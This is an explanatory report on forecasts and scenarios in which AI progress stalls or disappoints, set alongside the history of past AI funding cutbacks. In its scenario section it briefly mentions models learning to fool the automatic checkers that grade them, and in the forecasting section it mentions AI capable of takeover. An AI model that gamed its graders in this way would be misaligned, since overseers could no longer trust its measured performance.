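# Planning for a future in which AI progress stalls or disappoints

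## What would count as AI progress stalling or disappointing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. During the 2020s, many governments, companies and charitable funders began planning for AI to transform economies within a few years. They are building data centres, funding research on how to control powerful systems, and preparing for large changes in employment. Progress up to December 2026 has been fast, but it may not continue, and even if it does, its effects may be smaller or later than these plans assume.

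Forecasters have spent less effort on the possibility that AI progress stalls than on more dramatic ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists five conditions that could bring on another AI "winter", a long lull in research progress: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash, or intervention by regulators. The review then sets the scenario aside and assumes that progress continues at some rate.

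### What the forecasts are about

Transformative AI is AI that causes civilisation-scale change, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. There is no agreed threshold for AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, while some forecasters require a system to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

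Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of machines automating all labour by 2116. People in the field call a forecast of when such AI will arrive a timeline. A timeline is most useful as a spread of probabilities over years, since a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. If no transformative change occurs within the period a plan covers, that is a status-quo outcome for the plan, however much AI has improved.

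Some disagreements about timelines come from forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability:** a system that can do the work exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** people build that capability into widely used products and working routines.
- **Societal transformation:** the effects begin to show at scale in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

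Decades can pass between the stages. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. AI may move faster, because companies can distribute software almost instantly (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system could help with its own roll-out. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

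### Four kinds of shortfall

In a capability stall, the best AI systems stop improving, or improve so much more slowly than before that a planner would hardly notice the gains. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws a parallel with passenger aircraft. Aircraft speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound. Air travel went on growing for decades at that speed. A technical ceiling on AI could likewise coincide with heavy investment and wide public acceptance.

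Progress can also slow without stopping. Researchers discovered new antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then more slowly as they ran out of ones that were easy to find with existing methods. Doctors kept prescribing the drugs they already had, which were still useful.

AI progress can also disappoint economically, if systems keep improving but their effects on output, work and profits fall well short of forecasts. The Faster, Please! newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (May 2026) describes what may be a small, early example. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had just set a record by completing some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours, but large firms were still reluctant to hand over such work. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes the possibility that this gap could last because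 legal, organisational and cultural barriers limit the use of very capable systems.

Disappointment could also mean a financial bust, in which investors withdraw and valuations collapse. Use of the web kept growing when internet shares crashed in 2000. A bust can also begin without a technical failure. In "Open Frontier", one of the UK's 2026 scenarios, the valuations of leading AI developers fall in 2028 partly because cheaper models that anyone can download and run prove good enough for most customers. Progress has also slowed in that scenario, but AI still displaces a considerable number of workers.

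One of these shortfalls can lead to another, since slower progress may deter the investment that further progress needs. Planners still have reason to distinguish between them, because a bust threatens lenders and pension funds, while an economic disappointment leaves a finance ministry without the growth it had budgeted for.

A deliberate slowdown belongs in a separate category. If governments or companies choose to hold back development, stronger AI remains within reach, because the chips, methods and skilled people are still there and a later decision can put them back to use. Anyone who mistook such a pause for a technical limit would stop preparing too soon. Hobbs and colleagues blur this distinction by listing deliberate policy among the possible causes of a stall. The UK scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can use them to test policies.

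### The slow futures that public bodies have described

The OECD paper was published in February 2026 and uses evidence up to October 2025. It describes four scenarios for 2030, two of them with slow progress, and gives no probabilities. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They answer knowledge questions well and finish short, clearly defined tasks, but they still invent facts, lose track of longer tasks and depend on people for detailed instructions and checking. Progress stops because of some hard limit. Larger models and more training in step-by-step reasoning may stop producing gains, developers may run short of data or computing power, or investment may drop sharply, and no new invention restores progress.

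In "Progress Slows", the field matures and researchers have already made the easy gains. Bigger models still perform better, but by less than developers hoped, so investors put in less money. AI in 2030 is still a useful assistant that can work alone on well-defined computer tasks and reason at a researcher's level in mathematics and science. It remains poor at learning new skills on the job, and robots are mostly limited to controlled places such as warehouses and laboratories.

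Hobbs and colleagues quantify both scenarios using a measure from METR, a research group. It is the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. For the stall, they double the level in their data and hold it there. For the slowdown, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so in software a doubling time of seven months grows to about nine, then twelve, then fifteen.

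| Kind of task | Level in the OECD's data | "Progress Stalls", mid-2030 | "Progress Slows", mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 12 hours | 1 day | over 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 2 hours | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 2.3 hours | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without intervention | 1.6 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| General computer use | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
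| Finding things on websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Simulated robot arm | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

The days in this table are 24 hours long, as shown in the science row, where doubling 741 minutes gives one "day". Two days of software engineering therefore means about 48 hours of expert effort, more than a normal working week.

The UK government has twice written scenarios in which AI progress is slow, and the two differ greatly. "AI Disappoints" appears in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which is dated January 2024 but was published in April 2025. In this scenario, AI in 2030 writes somewhat better text than it did in the early 2020s but still makes factual mistakes, struggles with multi-step work such as complex reasoning, and usually needs close supervision. The causes are persistent accuracy problems, a shortage of good data, and an "AI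 bust" in 2025, after which investors turn to nuclear fusion and quantum computing.

"Slow Burn" is the equivalent in the 2026 set of scenarios. In it, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and handles well-defined errands as well as a competent human assistant. It is weak at open-ended work and original insight, and it retains little of what it learns in use. Progress slows only after 2028, because of limits on computing power, current model designs and data about specialised jobs. A market correction in 2028 slows growth but does not cause a recession in the UK. Employers use AI widely but give it little freedom to act because of legal constraints, concerns about reliability and public hostility, and the gain to the economy is minimal. "Slow Burn" combines slower progress, economic disappointment and a bust, which are three of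 the four shortfalls.

Both UK scenarios score 1 out of 5 for capability, the lowest mark. In little more than two years, the least capable AI that officials thought worth planning for went from a chatbot that needs constant supervision to a system that writes almost all software.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, tells a similar story in "Plateau", part of its *The future of AI*. The narrative stops in 2029, so any picture of 2030 drawn from it is an inference. By then coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each have tens of millions of users, and small models run on phones and laptops, but agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) remain unreliable over long jobs. Developers have used up the good text on the internet, and artificial substitutes are costly and ineffective. Training by trial and error stops generalising because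 models learn to fool the automatic checkers that grade them. Recession and a trade war then deplete funding. In one ending, a last, enormous training run brings only modest gains and AI shares plunge, but everyday use continues. In the other, the training run succeeds and rapid progress resumes.

### The scenarios against December 2026

An AI model exceeded the limit in the OECD's stalled scenario two months before the OECD paper appeared. The scenario allows for four-hour tasks in 2030, but METR put Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at nearly five hours in December 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's figure for the next version, released in February 2026, as 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, or two full working days, in May. Task length would only have to triple in the four years after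 May 2026 to match the 48 hours that the "Progress Slows" scenario gives for mid-2030.

The older scenarios have held up no better. Investors did not flee in 2025; capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. CFG's "Plateau" has progress levelling off by late 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) described the opposite in November 2026. "Slow Burn" has held up best, mainly because it puts the slowdown after 2028.

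In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's hours rest on a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar, and cover only software tasks. According to Hobbs and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed tasks of 217 minutes at 50% success but only 26 minutes at 80%. The estimates are also noisy. Lee points out that METR's range for the 12-hour result ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that the test tasks are tidier and more self-contained than most office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

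These objections weaken the claim that AI can do a software engineer's job. They weaken the comparison with the OECD's four-hour figure much less, because that figure is also for a 50% success rate on self-contained software tasks. Even the bottom of METR's range for the February model is above four hours.

Recognising a stall is a harder problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A longer doubling time might therefore mean that the steps have become harder, even if progress has not slowed. Once models solve most of the tasks in a test, as they now nearly do in METR's, researchers can no longer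 use the results to tell a plateau from a large improvement. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities are getting harder to measure as well as improving.

If progress stopped in December 2026, AI would still be much more capable than most of the published slow scenarios describe. Systems would often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, though their reliability would be uneven and they would do worse on messy work. Much of their effect would be still to come, as companies built them into products, added checks where they fail and reorganised work around them. If electrification is any guide, that could take many years. The Government Office for Science expects further gains from such integration even in a marked slowdown. Its outlook for "Slow Burn" adds that developers would keep looking for new designs throughout, and that a sudden breakthrough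 after a quiet decade could find institutions unprepared.

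## How likely do forecasters think a slow outcome is?

Nearly all forecasters who publish probabilities rather than a single year give some chance that transformative AI will come late. Up to the summer of 2026, individual forecasters put the chance that it would not arrive by the mid-2030s at between about a quarter and more than half. In November, several of them shifted to much earlier dates, largely because of one report on progress at Anthropic.

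### Peak, median, interval and tail

A typical timeline is a lopsided curve that rises steeply over the next few years, peaks, and then trails off over several decades in a long tail. The peak, or mode, is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and it falls later than the peak because so much of the curve lies to the right. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability.

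A forecast can peak early and still leave some probability for much later dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent believer in the early arrival of advanced AI. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo estimated when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His curve peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates more than about 25 years away. A newspaper that reported his forecast as "2028" would have named a year by which he thought AI probably wouldn't have reached that level. Readers made a similar mistake with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most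 likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's curve by American presidential terms. The current term gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and everything later 24%. This implies a 37% chance of no such system by January 2033 and a 24% chance of none by January 2037.

Ord's own forecast is broader. He forecasts transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord kept the median at 2038 but said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

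The tail is long partly because the inputs to AI research are unlikely to keep growing at today's rate. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years. If AI has not reached a milestone by the early 2030s, each year after that would bring less progress toward it.

### The forecasts as of December 2026

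The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time towards earlier dates. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that codes well enough that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the project's Brendan Halstead put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model had given 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead considered too confident.

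The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

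Some well-informed readers of the same evidence did not go this far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned that a plan with no fallback for a later date is a bad plan. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had been more cautious in mid-2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

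In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. Legg uses the term for an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, which is a much lower bar than matching the best expert in every field.

Panels of experts have generally expected slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked members to compare three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. The slow and moderate scenarios fall short of that. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the best match and 28% to choose "slow"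 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), which leaves 49% for "moderate".

LEAP asked what share of its members would pick each scenario at the end of 2030, so these percentages are not quite probabilities. An expert who was certain that AI would end up halfway between slow and moderate could answer 50% for each. A critical post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), drew attention to this wording and objected that even the slow scenario describes very advanced AI. Because members had to choose the closest match, "slow" would cover both a complete stall and a good deal of useful progress. "Moderate" progress might not be transformative either, so for a planner asking about transformative AI, the 77% who would not choose "rapid" is a more relevant LEAP figure than the 28% for "slow".

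The LEAP figures date from late 2025, so they don't reflect progress in 2026. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports on a later survey, in which 69 economists considered similar scenarios. On average, they gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance and moderate progress 47%, leaving 39% for something slower. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period, as Ord notes, but the community's forecast still covers a very wide range of dates. The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, with its median of 2047, is now mainly of historical interest. Its timelines were already about 30% shorter than those in the 2022 round.

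The table shows the chance that each milestone has *not* arrived by the end of the year given, unless the entry names another date. "At most" marks an upper limit inferred from a forecast for an earlier year. Ranges come from the nearest dates the forecaster gave.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Not by 2030 | Not by 2035 | Not by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that can do the thinking people typically can | Under 50% | – | – |
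| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, if nobody slows development | At most 65% | – | – |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | An automated coder, if nobody slows development | 40% (January 2030) | 20% (January 2035) | – |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, mid-2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50–75% | About 50% | 25–50% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, since replaced | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 50% | 24–37% | 10–24% |
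| Ord, in Wiblin, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | About 80% | Over 50% | Just under 50% |
| LEAP, Murphy and colleagues, late 2025 | A world closest to "rapid progress" | 77% of panel | – | – |

All of these figures include futures in which AI improves every year but has not yet reached the milestone. The chance of a capability stall must therefore be lower, perhaps much lower.

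### What could slow progress

A shortage of computing power is one obvious thing that could slow AI progress, and Alexander expects one around 2028. It could slow progress more than forecasters assume if researchers need ever more chips to discover better methods, as well as to train bigger models.

Electricity and memory chips could also run short. The International Energy Agency has warned that grid connection delays could hold up planned data centres. Only a few companies make the advanced memory that AI chips need, and new factories take years to build. These shortages would slow the build-out but not end it. The agency still projects that data centres' electricity use will double by 2030.

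Funding could fall more suddenly. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and in one of its three forecasting methods it assumes that growth will slow to between five and seven times a year. Investors who have paid for several more years of such growth might withdraw if it stopped. AI development could still continue after a crash. Ord describes a possible 2035 in which a burst bubble has removed the overextended early leaders and other companies have replaced them.

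Governments and companies could also slow AI on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The AI Futures Project deliberately leaves such slowdowns out of its forecasts, so anyone who thinks an effective one is likely should expect later dates than the group publishes.

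Finally, the research may get harder. AI has learned largely from human work, and Alexander points out that there are fewer examples of work at the top of the human range. AI also has trouble learning on the job, and the notes that current systems keep may be a poor substitute for real memory. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland worried that artificial training data might not make up for a shortage of real data. Halstead thought that poor judgement, or a tendency to do something other than what users want, could become the main limit on progress once technical skill was plentiful.

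### The evidence that progress is speeding up

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, assessing how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they conclude that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

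The central estimate is that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for four fifths of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project had not expected this so soon. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then made several new projections of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives the summer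 or early autumn of 2027. Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027.

METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the report was missing too much. The index also covers tasks that are easy to mark, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration is clear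 only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

METR saw no sign that a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would slow AI progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding. Its researchers changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the assessment, Infobae reports, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding also covers only one year, so it provides very little evidence about 2030 or 2035.

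The new, earlier forecasts are not independent of one another either. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on theirs, and other forecasters changed their timelines in response to it, so an error in the report would make many of the forecasts wrong.

Forecasters' recent record also gives good reason to move the panel forecasts earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. But 18 months of results can't show much about the long tail, because a forecaster can underestimate progress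 in 2026 and still be right that a later step will be hard.

Data from real workplaces suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's tests would predict. Naam still calls the capabilities impressive. The analysis contains little or no data from Anthropic, so it does not directly contradict METR's finding. Both could be correct if AI is improving very quickly on tasks with clear answers and much more slowly on messy ones.

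### Institutions as the limit on speed

In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on institutions than on capability. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI can spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions adapt to it, however quickly researchers invent new methods, so the large economic effects will take decades. They expect adoption to be slowest where errors can endanger people.

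Forecasters with quite different views on capability give some support to the idea that AI's effect on work may lag behind what it can do. Alexander gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. His median date for the capability is 2034, which suggests a median somewhere in the 2040s for the effect on work, although medians of skewed distributions do not add exactly. The economists in the survey that Futurism describes thought that even rapid AI progress would reduce the share of American adults in the labour force only from about 62% to 59% by 2030.

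In the interview with Wiblin, Ord adds that inexperience could cause delay, as well as regulation and reluctant managers. A new superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant recent graduate. It would learn faster than anyone, but it would not yet know a company's culture, have the trust of colleagues or have lived through a business cycle. Ord thinks acquiring this experience could add anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

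There are good replies to this. Copies of a system can pool what they learn, and simulations could replace some experience. Alexander points out that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer did at the same stage. The argument from institutions is also weaker for some risks. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but criminals could use AI to break into its computers before then.

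### Which disagreements are real

Much of the spread in the table comes from different definitions. Legg gives better-than-even odds that AI will be able to do the thinking of a typical person before 2028, while Ord's median of 2038 is for AI that could take over the world. The first could exist ten years before the second, so the two forecasts don't necessarily conflict. Halstead's forecast is for an automated coder, a narrower target than either. The forecasts also differ in what they assume or measure. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows development down, and the LEAP panel forecast its own later opinion.

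Forecasters still disagree when they all answer the same question. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and Ord shows that their medians differed widely. Kokotajlo then moved his dates later and Erdil moved his earlier, but Erdil's median for full automation of remote work was still 2045.

Forecasters disagree about what will happen when AI does most of the work of improving AI. Lifland and colleagues expect each improvement to speed up the next. Ord thinks this will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, partly because it is unclear whether progress needs mostly small adjustments, which AI may manage, or rare new ideas, which it may not produce. Forecasters also disagree about how much gains on tidy tests carry over to ordinary work. Data like those Naam used, from more companies, should narrow that dispute fairly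 soon.

The disagreement about institutions will last longer, because nobody can observe how quickly a society absorbs very capable AI until it has some. The capability forecasts matter most to an official preparing for misuse of AI, and a long delay in capabilities now seems less likely than it did in the summer. An official planning tax revenue or pensions needs to know when AI will change the economy, and several forecasters who expect powerful systems within a few years would not be surprised if that took until the 2040s.

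## What happened when earlier AI programmes disappointed?

Funders have cut AI research several times after its results fell short of forecasts. Researchers usually count two AI winters, one in the mid-1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. Governments had paid for much of the work, so a few officials could decide what to cut.

### ALPAC and Lighthill

In the 1950s, American agencies began funding research on translation by computer and closely followed similar Soviet work. By 1964 they wanted advice on whether to continue the funding. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that the machines were no faster than human translators and that there was no shortage of translators.

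Substantial American funding for machine translation then stopped for about twenty years, according to the translation company Pangeanic. The committee probably gets too much of the blame. Nelson (1967) reported that the agencies had already been losing confidence and cutting their spending for four or five years. The committee also favoured further research on computers and language in general, and Hutchins (1996) notes that people often forget or misunderstand what it wrote. The US Air Force still found rough translations useful, so it kept using its translation machine until 1970 and then replaced it with a newer system.

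Britain's equivalent of the ALPAC report covered the whole of AI. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects and asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), was pessimistic about much of it, and British support then shrank to a few universities. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy objected to both the verdict and the method. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* points out that Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and named many authors but no specific papers. ALPAC had at least compared a product with the alternative its customers already had, and had commissioned an evaluation of translation quality. Lighthill had the much harder task of judging an entire field's prospects from a survey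 of its results so far.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began planning a "fifth generation" of computers. Its earlier computing programmes had tried to catch up with Western industry, but this time it wanted to lead. After more than a hundred committee meetings, it set up an institute called ICOT in 1982 to run a ten-year project.

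The planners expected the computers of the 1990s to spend much of their time reasoning from stored knowledge. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They also decided to build new machines for these programs, with many processors working in parallel. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the formal target as a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second.

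Japan's trade ministry, MITI, paid the whole cost of the Fifth Generation Computer Project. It spent about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four and 25 billion in the last four, which included a one-year extension. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

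ICOT came fairly close to the formal target. Its largest machine had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's Information Processing Society. Kahaner's figures imply about 200,000 inferences a second for each processor, so the whole machine could have made roughly 100 million, the bottom of the target range, if every processor worked at full speed. ICOT also wrote a new programming language and a complete operating system, both of which foreign specialists admired.

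Japanese computer companies did not want the results of the Fifth Generation project. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give the software to anyone who asked (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he thought economic impact was an unfair test of basic research. He believed the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's actual targets.

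The hardware was the main mistake. *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (Stevens, 1992), an evaluation from the American Argonne National Laboratory, concluded that special-purpose machines were no faster than general-purpose ones for this kind of work. Because ICOT's software ran properly only on ICOT's machines, few people elsewhere could use it. When the main project closed in March 1993, ICOT began a two-year follow-on project to move the software to ordinary computers running Unix.

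MITI had tried to guard against this sort of error. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes how ICOT planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, with a budget that depended on results so far. But a team can make good progress towards its own goals while the rest of the industry moves in another direction. The reviews did not lead ICOT to abandon special hardware, even as general-purpose machines became cheaper and faster.

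Most of the foreign evaluators were logic programming researchers with an interest in the project's survival. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992), one of the evaluators, compared their workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, as speaker after speaker urged the officials to extend ICOT's life. The evaluators' criticism of the hardware is therefore more convincing than their praise for the rest of the project.

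### Britain's Alvey programme

Western governments responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project long before anyone knew whether it would work. In April 1983, the British government announced a five-year, £350 million research programme named after John Alvey, who had chaired the committee that proposed it. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1983), Lord Avebury asked how much Japan was spending on the project. The minister, Lord Trefgarne, replied that he had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report but was sure it was "fairly substantial".

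The programme covered software engineering, chip design, how people interact with computers, and "intelligent knowledge based systems" (AI). The government would pay for all £50 million of the work done by universities and half of the £300 million done by companies, with the companies paying the rest. The government's share, about £200 million, would come from existing departmental budgets. Alvey's committee had wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers refused because they feared that companies with so little of their own money at stake would do research for its own sake.

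In *Look Back in Alvey*, Brian Oakley, who directed the Alvey programme from 1983 to 1987, explains why support for research is not enough. He credits the programme with a pool of highly skilled technologists, better collaboration between companies and universities, and new techniques in industry. But he concedes that it had not yet led to many commercially successful products, even though companies had to pay half the cost. He blames this partly on high British interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing in what the research had made possible.

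Alvey is therefore closer to an economic disappointment than to a capability stall. Stansell's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reported that an official committee recommended spending another $1.5 billion on a follow-on programme. Nearly half of this was for applications, which Alvey had lacked.

### America's Strategic Computing programme

The American programme was larger and more ambitious. Between 1983 and 1993 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, spent an extra $1.0 billion on machine intelligence. In the standard history, *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) attribute the programme to fear of Japan, President Reagan's defence build-up, a belief among DARPA's researchers that the technology was ripe, and the partnership between two DARPA managers, Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper.

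Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together and see which applications became possible. Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for specific products. Cooper prevailed, and DARPA promised three. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, each was meant to win over one of the military services: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. Many of these plans relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

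Roland and Shiman describe what became of the main parts:

| Part of the programme | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | DARPA cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon University continued with its own research vehicles |
| Pilot's Associate | DARPA cancelled it after getting some useful components |
| Naval battle management | The Navy got two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis |
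| General-purpose expert system | Researchers never managed to build one, though systems made for a single task worked |
| Computer vision | Researchers found no method that worked consistently |
| Speech recognition and language | Researchers met or exceeded the goals set in 1983 |
| Massively parallel computers | They worked and were very fast, but were hard to program for most tasks |
| MOSIS, a service that made chips to researchers' own designs | DARPA went on paying for it as a public good |

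Two of the three products that DARPA had used to sell the programme failed because they needed advances in computer vision and general reasoning that did not come. DARPA added other applications later, when it knew more about what expert systems could do, and some of these did much better. DART, a program for planning military transport, was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that it is often credited with repaying everything the programme spent on AI.

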